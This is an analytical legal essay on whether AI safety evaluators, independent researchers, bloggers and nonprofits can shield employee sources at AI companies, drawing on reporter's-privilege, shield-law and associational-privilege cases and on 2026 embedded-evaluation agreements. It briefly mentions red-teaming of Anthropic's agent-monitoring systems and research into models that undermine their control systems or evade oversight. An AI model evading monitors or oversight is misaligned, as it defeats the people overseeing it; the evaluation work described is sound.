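In 1999 and 2000, American Savings Bank invested about $83 million in securities that its broker, PaineWebber, had designed for it. The bank's regulator then said the investment was illegal because part of it was too risky. When PaineWebber refused to take the securities back, the bank sued and subpoenaed Fitch, which had discussed the deal with PaineWebber. Fitch claimed the protection of New York's shield law, arguing that, like a journalist, it researched matters of public concern and published the results. The trial judge held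 Fitch in contempt.

The Second Circuit upheld that order in *In re Fitch, Inc.* (2003) for two main reasons. First, Fitch seemed to choose what to cover based on its clients' needs. One of its managing directors could not recall the agency rating any transaction without somebody paying it a fee. Second, Fitch had helped shape what it was rating. Emails and faxes showed an employee suggesting changes that would help PaineWebber get the rating it wanted, and the judges thought this was not how a journalist normally deals with a subject.

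The judges in *Fitch* ruled narrowly and did not decide whether a rating agency could ever qualify for the privilege. They also found compelling reasoning in two earlier decisions that favoured Standard & Poor's, a competitor of Fitch. In one, *In re Pan Am Corp.* (1993), it mattered to the New York federal court that Standard & Poor's rated nearly all public debt, whether or not the issuer hired it. The year after *Fitch*, Judge Feikens found in *Compuware v. Moody's* (2004) that Moody's, another agency, did qualify under the New York law. An agency therefore doesn't automatically lose the privilege by taking money from the companies it covers.

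The court in *Fitch* interpreted New York's shield law, which protects professional journalists, and other shield laws have different definitions. But both sides agreed that the New York law was more protective than the federal privilege, so Fitch would probably have done no better under the First Amendment.

An AI evaluator's closest equivalent to the PaineWebber emails would be advice on how to improve a model or its safeguards. Companies often give evaluators access in order to get such advice. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the results informs the public, but a judge applying *Fitch* might still see the evaluator as a security consultant who also publishes.

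### What the 2026 agreements allow

Whether an evaluator looks more like a consultant or a reporter depends partly on its contract. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In a Ukrainian report, Dmytro Syzov (2026) wrote that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

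METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to keep out confidential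 information that could help other AI developers.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would work with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI had set out for outside assessors in September already included time to fix problems before the findings came out.

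Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

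Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it must show OpenAI the report before release, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

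Many safety researchers complained that these arrangements fell far short of the access OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Limited access weakens an assessment without making the evaluator less like a journalist, since reporters rarely get any access at all.

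The restrictions on publishing matter more to the privilege. A delay should do little harm to a claim of privilege if the evaluator planned from the start to publish. A redaction right is a bigger problem when the evaluator knows in advance that some information can never appear. If an engineer tells Transluce about a failure in an internal-only model, OpenAI could argue that Transluce never intended to publish the information because it had agreed not to. Transluce could reply that it collected the information for a public report whose conclusions depend on it. No court seems to have considered that argument.

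*Berlinger* raises a similar difficulty, because Leval was worried about people who publish to promote someone else's interests. A company that can approve an evaluator's staff and remove its evidence has some influence over what the evaluator publishes, and it has a stake in the subject. But an evaluator that can criticise its host in public isn't publishing to promote the host's interests, and it would be odd if OpenAI could defeat an evaluator's privilege by pointing to restrictions that OpenAI itself had demanded. The evaluator would still have the burden of proof, as Berlinger did.

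Of the four organisations working with OpenAI, Transluce probably has the best evidence of independence, because it refused payment and kept editorial control. It also does public research and investigates incidents outside the agreement, which helps distinguish it from an agency that covers only its clients. Goodfire would have more trouble showing independence, because its work includes monitoring and debugging OpenAI's training runs and OpenAI named its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

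### When an employee says something outside the scope

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI has a scheduled conversation with an Apollo evaluator about whether training rewards models for evading oversight. As the evaluator is leaving, the engineer tells him that managers ignored a colleague's warning about a consumer product that Apollo is not assessing. She asks him not to say who told him.

He can't publish it on her word alone. He could ask OpenAI to attest to the information, but that would reveal that somebody had mentioned it, and OpenAI might be able to identify her from the few employees on his meeting schedule that week. He could try to prove it independently, but the access Apollo negotiated probably wouldn't cover the records he needs. He could ask for wider access, as Transluce can under its own agreement, but suddenly requesting files on an unrelated product would give OpenAI much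 the same clue.

OpenAI might also find out without a subpoena or a reporter's privilege dispute. If he typed up the conversation on a company-supplied device, OpenAI may be able to read his notes. It can also question the engineer, as it reportedly questioned Tomek Korbak and two colleagues. Korbak said he was fired over his communication with METR even though that was part of his job, so an engineer who goes beyond the agreed subject can expect less tolerance.

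If OpenAI subpoenaed the evaluator, his claim to the privilege would be weak. It helps that he met the engineer to gather material for a public report. But the report was on a different subject from her remark, he could not publish the remark without OpenAI's help or other evidence, and she had volunteered it to someone OpenAI had invited into the building. He could compare the remark to an unsolicited tip, but he would have to show that he decided to pursue it for publication, and his contract makes that hard to believe.

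An employee who takes a warning to METR might be safer at Anthropic, at least at first. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, so a warning about how the company handles those risks is more likely to be an authorised conversation than a leak. But that encouragement is not a promise to keep her name from her managers. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on its agreement with Anthropic.

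A different problem arises if the subpoena comes from someone else, such as a family suing OpenAI over harm from the consumer product. The evaluator would then be in Fitch's position, holding information about a client that the client's opponent wants. The confidentiality terms would not excuse him from obeying a court. Cusumano and Yoffie's agreement with Netscape let them disclose proprietary information under a court order, but only after giving Netscape notice and a chance to object. If an evaluator's agreement has a similar clause, he may have to tell OpenAI about the subpoena, which could reveal the conversation to the engineer's employer.

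Companies and evaluators could solve part of this problem by contract. A company could promise not to ask which employee told an evaluator something, let evaluators keep interview notes on their own devices, and name a person who can receive concerns outside the evaluation's scope. The company would lose some ability to investigate leaks, so it might insist on an exception for trade secrets that reach a competitor. The promise would bind the company, which is the party most likely to want the source's name, but not prosecutors or other litigants.

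Until a contract includes such terms, the evaluator should explain the limits before an interview and repeat them if the engineer starts to stray from the agreed subject. He could also tell her about other routes. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. If she still prefers to tell him, she should first know that he may be unable to publish what she says or to protect her name.

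## What state shield laws say about bloggers, nonprofits and researchers

A researcher with a weak claim to the First Amendment privilege may still be able to use a state shield law. Federal judges look mainly at why someone was gathering information, while state legislatures wrote their own definitions of who is covered, often before the web existed. Many of these definitions depend on whether a person earns a living from news or on where they publish it. A researcher can therefore qualify in one state but not in another for the same leak.

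### Seven definitions

California's legislature passed its first shield law, for newspaper employees, in 1935 (*Delaney v. Superior Court*, Supreme Court of California, 1990). Voters added the protection to the state constitution in 1980, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Article I, section 2(b) of the *California Constitution* covers publishers, editors, reporters and anyone else "connected with or employed upon" a newspaper, a magazine or any "other periodical publication", and *Evidence Code section 1070* is worded almost identically. Both provisions also cover wire services, radio and television. Neither mentions pay, so a volunteer newsletter editor could qualify.

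New York's Civil Rights Law section 79-h protects newscasters and any "professional journalist", meaning someone who gathers or prepares news "for gain or livelihood". The news must be intended for a newspaper, magazine, news agency or other professional medium that regularly researches news for the public. Fitch, the credit rating agency, lost its claim to protection under this definition. A professional journalist gets absolute protection for a confidential source and qualified protection for everything else.

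Delaware's definition is well suited to people who monitor AI companies. It covers any "journalist, scholar, educator, polemicist, or other individual" who was earning their principal livelihood by obtaining or preparing information for the general public when they obtained the information at issue. It also covers anyone who had spent at least 20 hours a week on that work, either in each of the previous three weeks or in four of the previous eight. Because the definition includes polemicists, who argue for one side, an advocacy group's hostility to a company shouldn't count against it. In a lawsuit, the person must swear that naming the source would break an understanding with the source or substantially hinder work with sources generally. The company can then get the name only by proving that this statement is untrue.

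Texas had no shield law when Vanessa Leggett went to jail in 2001. Its 2009 law covers people who gather or publish news for a "substantial portion" of their livelihood or for substantial financial gain. It also covers a "scholar, or researcher employed by an institution of higher education", whether or not they earn money from news. A computer scientist at the University of Texas can rely on that provision, but an independent researcher living on a small grant probably can't.

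Minnesota protects anyone "directly engaged in" gathering or publishing information for the public, in any medium and whether or not they are paid, though a company could point out that the law's stated purpose is to protect "the news media". The District of Columbia also accepts any printed or electronic means of disseminating news, but it protects only people who are or have been "employed by the news media", which could be a problem for a writer who works alone.

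| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Is pay required? | Which medium counts | Is a source's name absolutely protected in a civil case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publishers, editors, reporters and others connected with a publication | No | Newspapers, magazines, other periodicals, wire services, radio and television | Nearly, for someone who is not a party to the case |
| New York | Professional journalists and newscasters | Yes | News organisations and other professional news media | Yes, if the source is confidential |
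| Delaware | Journalists, scholars, educators, polemicists and others | No, if the person works enough hours | Any means of mass reproduction available to the public | Yes, if the person truthfully swears the required statement |
| Texas | People who make substantial income from news, and university researchers | Yes, either from news or as a university employee | A long list that includes internet companies | No, a court applies a balancing test |
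| Minnesota | Anyone directly engaged in gathering or publishing information for the public | No | Any | No, there are exceptions for evidence of serious crime and for defamation |
| New Jersey | People connected with news media | No | Listed news media and "similar" ones | Yes, unless it conflicts with a constitutional right |
| District of Columbia | People employed by the news media | Employment is required | Any means of disseminating news to the public | Yes |

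An AI company could try to use Minnesota's crime exception in a civil suit. That exception requires clear and convincing evidence that the information is relevant to a serious crime, that there is no less harmful way to get it, and that disclosure is necessary to prevent injustice. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, so the company could argue that the engineer's name is evidence of one. The company would have a harder time showing injustice if she had leaked only the result of a failed safety test.

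### The websites that published Apple's plans

The most useful precedent for online writers comes from Apple's search for a leaker among its own staff. In November 2004, two websites that covered Apple published details of an unreleased device, code-named Asteroid, for connecting microphones and guitars to a Mac. One site, PowerPage, had nine editors and reporters and about 300,000 visits a month. The main writer for the other, Apple Insider, used the pseudonym Kasper Jade. Much of the information seemed to come from slides marked "Apple Need-to-Know Confidential".

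Apple sued the unknown leakers for misappropriating trade secrets and obtained permission to subpoena the websites and PowerPage's email host. The trial judge refused to block the subpoenas. He assumed that the writers were journalists but thought this did not entitle them to break the law, and he saw no public interest in what they had published.

In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. Apple had argued that the shield law didn't cover "posting information on a website", and that otherwise anybody with a computer could claim its protection. The court replied that the sites' operators had gathered news in order to publish it there, which was "conceptually indistinguishable from publishing a newspaper". It contrasted this with a casual visitor leaving a comment on an open forum.

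The judges also declined to decide what counts as "legitimate" journalism, because they could think of no workable test for it. Apple complained that PowerPage had just copied its material, but the judges thought a reporter who finds newsworthy documents shouldn't lose protection because a publication prints them instead of summarising them. An AI researcher who publishes a company's internal test results with little commentary could use the same argument.

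The judges had more trouble with "periodical publication" because both sites posted articles when they were ready rather than in regular issues. But everyone considers the *New Yorker* a periodical, even though it published 47 issues a year instead of 52. When the legislature added the phrase in 1974, a committee report said that newsletters would clearly qualify. The judges concluded that the phrase covers "all ongoing, recurring news publications" but not books, pamphlets, flyers or monographs.

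Ronald Watkins, whose interviews the Ninth Circuit protected in *Shoen*, might not have qualified under California's shield law because he was writing a book. Someone in California who publishes one long investigation may likewise have a better claim under the First Amendment than under state law. State law may be better for a writer with a weekly newsletter, because it doesn't require proof that the writer intended to publish when the research began.

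The court then held that the constitutional privilege protected the websites too, mainly because Apple hadn't tried hard enough to find the leaker itself. Apple had interviewed 29 employees who knew of the slides, and all denied sharing them. But it hadn't questioned anyone under oath or explained what its computer logs might show about who had copied or printed the file. The judges noted that an employee who expects to be fired for confessing has little reason to tell an investigator the truth.

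The California Court of Appeal was particularly wary of companies that sue only to find out whom to discipline. An employer could sue unnamed defendants, use subpoenas to identify the disloyal employee, and then drop the case. The court called using the courts as an arm of a company's personnel department a "gross impropriety." An AI company that has already fired the employee and shows no interest in taking its lawsuit to judgment could face the same criticism.

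Apple also claimed that the public could have no interest in its trade secrets. The judges disagreed, because businesses sometimes hide practices that endanger a whole community. This reasoning applies much more strongly to a leak about a dangerous AI model than to one about an accessory for recording guitars. The company would have a stronger argument if the leak revealed the model's design instead of its dangers, because the judges stressed that the Asteroid articles had given away no new technology.

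### A message board and a blog

Shellee Hale was a life coach in Washington State who began investigating the online pornography industry after men posing as clients exposed themselves to her over webcams. She said she attended six trade shows, interviewed people in the industry and spoke to sources in confidence about a data breach at Too Much Media, a New Jersey software company. She planned to publish her findings on a site called Pornafia, but she never launched its news magazine. Unlike the operators of PowerPage and Apple Insider, who ran established news sites, Hale posted on Oprano, a message board for the industry. Her posts suggested that Too Much Media had profited from the breach and that its owners threatened people who questioned them. The company and its owners sued her for defamation.

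In *Too Much Media, LLC v. Hale* (2011), the Supreme Court of New Jersey denied Hale the protection of the state's shield law. The law requires a connection to "news media", which it defines as newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and other "similar" means of giving news to the public. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner, who wrote the opinion, didn't think a message board was similar. He compared Hale's posts to a pamphlet of unscreened letters to the editor. Her website, Pornafia, didn't support her claim because she hadn't published the relevant comments there.

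Several press and civil liberties groups asked the court to look mainly at a person's intent, as federal courts do. Rabner refused, because the statute requires both a purpose of gathering news and a connection to news media. Hale would have lost even if she had intended to inform the public from the first day of her research.

The decision was still better for online writers than the lower court's, which had faulted Hale for having no press credentials, producing no notes of her interviews and failing to get the company's side of the story. Rabner held that the statute required none of this and wrote that even a single blogger might qualify. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *N.J. shield law not limited to professional journalists* reported that online publications should now find it easier to invoke the law. A sworn statement will usually be enough for an established reporter,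 but a self-appointed journalist with little track record can expect a more thorough hearing.

New Jersey's law also protects a source whether or not anyone promised confidentiality, and it can apply to a conversation at a party if the researcher was collecting information to publish. It doesn't apply if the researcher deliberately hid from the source that they were reporting. An engineer who tells a friend something over dinner, without knowing that the friend writes about her employer, could therefore be unprotected.

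Rabner emphasised that the privilege is absolute in civil defamation cases. This probably made him more careful about who could claim it, because a judge who accepts a claim cannot then weigh it against the other side's need. Courts can be more generous about who may claim a qualified privilege. In 2010 New Hampshire's highest court accepted that a qualified privilege under the state constitution could protect a website that tracked troubled mortgage lenders and had posted a company's confidential loan document. It sent the case back for the trial judge to balance the two sides' interests. A website that tracks safety failures at AI companies would do similar work.

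The other well-known refusal gives less guidance. Crystal Cox, a Montana blogger, accused a bankruptcy trustee, Kevin Padrick, and his firm, Obsidian Finance, of fraud and other crimes, and they sued her for defamation in Oregon. In *Obsidian Finance Group, LLC et al v. Cox* (2011), Judge Marco Hernandez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon gave two reasons why Oregon's shield law didn't let her withhold her source. She had shown no affiliation with a newspaper, magazine, book, pamphlet or other medium listed in the statute, and the law doesn't protect a defamation defendant who bases her defence on what a source told her.

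Hernandez's first reason is weak. Oregon's law covers people connected with "any medium of communication to the public", and its list of media is expressly incomplete. A blog that anyone can read seems to fit the law's description at least as well as a pamphlet. His second reason, which has nothing to do with blogging, would have been enough to decide the question.

After a jury awarded the plaintiffs $2.5 million, many bloggers feared they had lost all protection. The Digital Media Law Project's *No, the Sky is Not Falling* (2011) argued that most commentators had misread the ruling. Hernandez had separately found that Cox was not "media" under defamation law, citing, among other things, her lack of training, fact-checking and interview notes. His list closely matched one that New Jersey's highest court had rejected less than six months earlier as a test for the state's shield law.

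In *Obsidian Finance Group, LLC v. Cox* (2012), Judge Hernandez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon clarified that he had not ruled that a blogger could never be media, but he refused to extend Oregon's shield law to everything on the internet. He noted that after Obsidian complained, Cox had offered to manage its online reputation for $2,500 a month.

The Ninth Circuit granted Cox a new trial in *Obsidian Finance Group v. Cox* (2014) because the First Amendment's limits on defamation claims also protect people who aren't trained journalists. The appeal was about the level of fault that Padrick and Obsidian had to prove, and it didn't change the shield law ruling. A company's lawyer can still cite that ruling against a blogger in Oregon, though a federal trial judge's reading of the shield law doesn't bind Oregon's state courts.

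### California's protection from contempt

The California provisions bar courts from holding a covered person in contempt for refusing to name a source. They don't cancel the subpoena or rule out other penalties.

This makes little difference if the researcher isn't a party to the lawsuit. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Mitchell v. Superior Court* (1984) that contempt is generally the only effective way to punish a witness who has no stake in the case, so such witnesses have "virtually absolute protection". The company can't overcome that protection by showing that it has questioned every employee and searched every log, though a criminal defendant sometimes can overcome it if the information is needed for a fair trial. Under this rule, Catherine Herridge would not have been fined $800 a day.

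But the researcher may have to wait for that protection. In 1990 Volkswagen wanted unpublished photographs from a newspaper, the *News-Press*. A judge ordered the paper to produce them for private inspection, and the paper went to an appeals court. The Supreme Court of California ruled that this was premature because no judge had yet held anyone in contempt. A researcher who relies only on the shield law might therefore have to disobey a court order before a higher court would intervene. The writers in *O'Grady* avoided this problem by also claiming the constitutional privilege, which blocks the demand itself.

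The shield law protects a researcher less if the company sues her. A judge can punish a party without holding them in contempt, including by entering judgment against them, and the shield law doesn't prevent that. If an AI company claims that a researcher unlawfully published its trade secrets and she won't say where she got them, she won't go to jail for refusing, but she could lose the case and have to pay damages.

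This gives a company a reason to sue the recipient, although suing is riskier than sending a subpoena. In *O'Grady*, Apple suggested that the website operators might have misappropriated its secrets but didn't sue them, and the judges wouldn't let Apple treat them as defendants unless it did. The judges also noted that an employer who sues may face a countersuit for malicious prosecution.

Apple took that risk when it sued the publisher of a third website, Think Secret, in January 2005. They settled almost three years later. The site closed, and its publisher revealed no sources.

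The effect of being sued on a person's shield-law protection depends on the state. New Jersey would have protected Hale's sources absolutely if she had qualified, even though she was a defendant. Oregon would have withdrawn Cox's protection because she was a defendant, even if its shield law had covered her blog. A recipient should therefore find out how their state treats defendants before publishing something the company might sue over.

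### When a state shield law applies

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, a recipient in a federal civil case can use a state shield law only where state law governs the claim or defence. Defamation is a state-law claim, so Hernandez, a federal judge, looked to Oregon's shield law. Yanping Chen sued under the federal Privacy Act, so Herridge couldn't use the District of Columbia's shield law, which protects sources absolutely, even though the court that fined her is in the District.

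An AI company whose engineer leaked information may be able to sue her for misappropriation of trade secrets as well as breach of contract. The trade secret claim can fall under state law or, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, under federal law. If the company includes a federal claim and files in federal court, it may be able to avoid the state shield law.

When a case includes both federal and state claims, courts usually apply federal privilege law to evidence that is relevant to both, because a witness can't reveal a name for one claim and keep it secret for another in the same trial. The children in *Von Bulow* had combined state claims with a federal racketeering claim, so Andrea Reynolds had to meet a federal test even though New York had a shield law.

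Apple didn't have this option in 2004. If it brought the same case now, it could add a federal claim, and the websites would probably have to rely on the First Amendment privilege alone. They might still win, because Apple skipped so many other ways of finding the leaker. A company that had questioned its staff under oath and examined its logs would have a much better chance in federal court. In a California state court, even those efforts wouldn't let it have a non-party punished for staying silent.

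The company needs a plausible federal claim. If the leaked information isn't a trade secret, a judge can dismiss that claim, and state privilege law would then govern any remaining claims. But a non-party can't ask for the dismissal, and if the defendant is an unidentified leaker, there may be nobody in court who can. The subpoena's recipient can at least argue, in a motion to quash, that the federal claim is too weak to justify the demand.

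A federal judge may also consider a state's policy when applying federal law, as the Third Circuit did with Pennsylvania's strong shield law in *Riley v. City of Chester*, a federal civil rights case. Judge Katsas was less receptive to Herridge's chart of state laws. State shield laws don't apply to federal grand juries, so the Texas statute wouldn't have kept Leggett out of jail even if it had existed in 2001.

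When state law applies, the parties may still disagree about which state's law to use. A federal court normally follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. In a state lawsuit, a company that wants evidence from someone in another state usually has to ask a court there to enforce the subpoena, and that court may insist on its own state's protections. In 2013 New York's highest court refused to send the reporter Jana Winter to Colorado to testify about her sources in a murder case. New York law absolutely protects confidential sources, and Colorado could have jailed her for refusing to name hers.

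That decision was 4–3, and recipients can't always count on their home state's law. A company's place of incorporation doesn't settle which state's law applies either, so a Berkeley researcher doesn't qualify as a "polemicist" under Delaware's law just because the AI company she criticises is incorporated there.

### A newsletter, a nonprofit report and a forum post

If state law governs and the company hasn't sued the recipient, a writer who has published a weekly Substack newsletter about AI companies for two years should qualify for protection in California. She edits and publishes it, it reports news, and it comes out regularly. It doesn't matter whether anyone pays for it. New Jersey would probably treat the newsletter as similar to a magazine, though she might have to testify about how she works. Minnesota's wording covers her too.

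She would have more difficulty in New York. If subscriptions pay her rent, she gathers news for a livelihood, but the company can argue that a newsletter with one writer isn't a "professional medium". If the newsletter is free and she supports herself as a programmer, she probably doesn't meet the definition. She would not qualify in Texas for the same reason. In Delaware she could still pass the hours test if she had spent 20 hours a week on the newsletter recently enough. A writer who did all her research during a month's holiday in June might qualify for protection for a tip she received that month, but not for one she received in October.

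For a nonprofit, the format of its work could matter more than its motives. *The OpenAI Files* was a single 50-page report, and a company could argue that it is the sort of monograph or pamphlet that *O'Grady* excluded. The Midas Project could reply that the report was part of its continuing publications about AI companies. That reply would be more convincing if the group had been publishing its findings in a regular bulletin when it conducted the interviews, because California protects the sources of information that a person obtains while connected with a periodical. A group that mainly lobbies and issues one report every two years would have trouble making that argument.

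Delaware's law suits a nonprofit much better. A full-time investigator who prepares reports for the public can satisfy the livelihood test, and a report doesn't have to be part of a series. A salary from a charity could meet New York's requirement of gain or livelihood, but researching news for the public would also have to be one of the charity's regular functions. In New Jersey, a company would probably compare the nonprofit to the public relations firm that a court refused to protect in 2000. The nonprofit's best reply would be that it investigates companies and publishes what it finds, whereas the firm had been hired to manage a client's bad publicity.

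Researchers who post on forums have the weakest claim in New Jersey and California. The European Audiovisual Observatory warned soon after *O'Grady* that the decision did not protect casual posters, and Hale lost even though she said she had conducted a detailed investigation. Rabner's main objection to Oprano was that nobody screened what people wrote, so a researcher could try to argue that a technical forum is different if its editors select posts before publishing them, though many forums moderate posts only after publication.

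The researcher would be safer publishing on their own regularly updated site and posting a link on the forum. The site should already exist when the engineer gets in touch, because both states tie the protection to a person's connection with a publication at the time they obtained the information, and Hale's plans for Pornafia did not qualify her.

A forum post is less of a problem in states that look at the person's work. A Texas university researcher can rely on their job, wherever they post. Minnesota's text doesn't distinguish between a forum and a newspaper. In Delaware, an independent researcher might count hours spent running tests for a public write-up as well as writing it, since the statute covers both obtaining and preparing information. They would need to show that they worked enough of those hours before the engineer told them anything, so a time record would help.

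## Protections that do not depend on being a journalist

People and groups not covered by the First Amendment privilege or a state shield law can still refuse some legal demands. Several protections apply regardless of the recipient's occupation, and one belongs to the source. They cover different things, so a group that can keep its donors secret may still have to name the engineer who tipped it off.

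### A group's members, donors and plans

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, was trying to drive the NAACP out of the state. He alleged that it was operating there illegally and demanded the names and addresses of all its Alabama members and agents. The NAACP handed over most of the records and identified its officers, but refused to name its ordinary members. A state judge held it in contempt and fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the contempt judgment. The NAACP had shown that members lost jobs and faced threats when their membership became known, and the justices reasoned that people will avoid joining a group if they expect such reprisals.

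Courts developed the associational privilege from this decision. It protects the freedom of a group and its members to work together in private, so nobody has to show that they are a journalist. The group claims the privilege for its members, because a member who went to court to keep her name secret would have to reveal it.

The leading case in the Ninth Circuit is about a political campaign. Two same-sex couples had sued to overturn Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. They asked its official sponsors for internal messages about campaign strategy, hoping to show that the measure appealed to hostility towards gay people. The trial judge reviewed 60 sample documents and ordered the sponsors to produce 21. He thought the privilege protected, at most, the names of ordinary volunteers.

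Judge Fisher (2010), in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, overturned that order for the Ninth Circuit and set out a test with two steps.

1. The group must produce some evidence that disclosure would lead to harassment, drive members away or otherwise discourage people from taking part.
2. The side that wants the information must then show that it is highly relevant to the case, that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information is unavailable elsewhere. The judge weighs that need against the harm to the group.

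The first step is fairly easy. A member of the campaign's executive committee said under oath that he would write more cautiously in future and might not sponsor another ballot measure. Fisher conceded that this evidence lacked detail but accepted it because the risk was obvious. The couples failed at the second step because the campaign had already agreed to give them everything it had sent to voters, and they could use expert witnesses to explain what those messages appealed to.

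Fisher also wrote that the privilege applies when both parties to a lawsuit are private. OpenAI's 2025 demand for Encode's communications about SB 53 therefore looks like a strong case for the privilege in California. Messages among Encode's staff about how to get a bill passed are campaign strategy, and they have little to do with whether OpenAI could lawfully restructure. Encode wouldn't have had to prove that it meant to inform the public in order to withhold them.

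A group with members inside AI companies might have better evidence of a chilling effect than the Proposition 8 campaign did, because it could point to the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026. At the first step, a court only considers whether disclosure would discourage people from associating with the group, and an employee who fears losing her job may stay away whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for those firings.

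### Whether a source belongs to the association

The privilege offers much less protection to someone who only supplies information. In a footnote, Fisher limited his ruling to private messages about strategy among the "core group" that planned the campaign, and left the trial judge to decide who was in that group. An engineer who reports a failed safety test to an advocacy group has usually not joined it, given it money or helped plan anything.

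The group's best reply comes from elsewhere in the same opinion, where Fisher wrote that the first step depends on whether disclosure would deter protected activity, not on the type of information. An advocacy group could argue that it can't campaign on AI safety without people who tell it what the companies are doing, and that those people will stop talking if a court exposes one of them. This is close to the argument for reporter's privilege, and a judge might be reluctant to accept it from a group that couldn't meet the conditions for that privilege.

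The core group can include people from more than one organisation. Opponents of Proposition 8, including a campaign run by the ACLU of Northern California, fought a similar demand for their documents, and the Ninth Circuit considered their appeal in 2010. The ACLU said afterwards that the court had made clear that the privilege covers private communications between coalition partners. It then handed over the documents so the case could proceed.

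So it matters what the engineer does. If she joins a weekly call where three nonprofits decide how to argue for a bill, she has a reasonable claim to be part of the association. She probably doesn't if she only sends one of them test results, although the staff's later emails about how to use the results in their campaign may be protected. Fisher also said the trial judge could let the campaign remove individuals' names from letters recruiting supporters, even though the letters were not privileged. A judge in an ordinary dispute might do the same for a source's name, but in a lawsuit to find a leaker, the name is what the plaintiff is seeking.

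A nonprofit could sign up its sources as members, but this might make things worse. A judge could see the membership as a tactic for gaining legal protection, and it would look bad for an engineer who later had to explain herself to her employer. Membership could also damage a claim to reporter's privilege in the Second Circuit, where *Chevron v. Berlinger* requires independence from people with a stake in the story. If the group called the engineer an ally to claim one privilege and an independent source to claim the other, the company would probably quote each argument against the other.

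### Donors in New Jersey and Texas

The Supreme Court returned to the subject on April 29, 2026, in a case about First Choice, a religious organisation that opposes abortion and runs five pregnancy centres in New Jersey. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed its donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and places of work. He said he wanted to ask donors whether First Choice had misled them into thinking it provided abortions, though his office had received no complaints about it from the public. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the suit because no judge had yet ordered First Choice to hand anything over.

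The justices unanimously let the suit in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* go ahead. According to McDonnell (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that an official demand for private donor information is enough to discourage reasonable people from associating with a group. Gorsuch rejected the attorney general's arguments that his subpoena had no force until a court enforced it, that he had spared people who gave through one website, and that he had promised to keep the names secret. In response to the last argument, Gorsuch asked whether it would have been enough in 1958 for Alabama to promise to keep the NAACP's membership rolls to itself.

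The justices decided only that First Choice had suffered an injury it could sue over. McDonnell, whose organisation filed a brief supporting First Choice, expects New Jersey to have difficulty defending the subpoena when the trial court considers whether it was lawful. First Choice sued under section 1983, which allows claims against people who use state power to violate constitutional rights. A nonprofit generally can't use section 1983 to sue an AI company for sending a subpoena, so it would still have to object or move to quash. But it could quote Gorsuch at the first step of the *Perry* test, because news of a company's subpoena may frighten off donors before anyone complies.

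The decision would be more directly useful if a state official investigated an AI nonprofit. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) suggests that recipients of state demands for information may now have more leverage to negotiate narrower ones. Retaliation for protected speech is a separate ground for challenging a demand. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit blocked Texas's attempt to get internal records from Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, finding that the state had probably retaliated against it for such speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters Shielded From Records Bid Over Musk’s X Report* (2025).

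Media Matters has had a harder time against a private company. After it reported that ads on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, appeared next to pro-Nazi content, X Corp. sued in November 2023, alleging that the group had manipulated images to drive advertisers away. X then demanded every donor's identity and home address, the time, place and amount of each gift, and Media Matters's communications with donors about X.

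The trial judge thought Media Matters probably had a First Amendment privilege, but he ruled that it had waived the privilege and ordered it to produce everything. He had told Media Matters to search for the documents and list in a privilege log any it was withholding. Over the next four months, it neither searched for nor logged the documents covered by two of the four requests, and it told X it was not looking for them separately.

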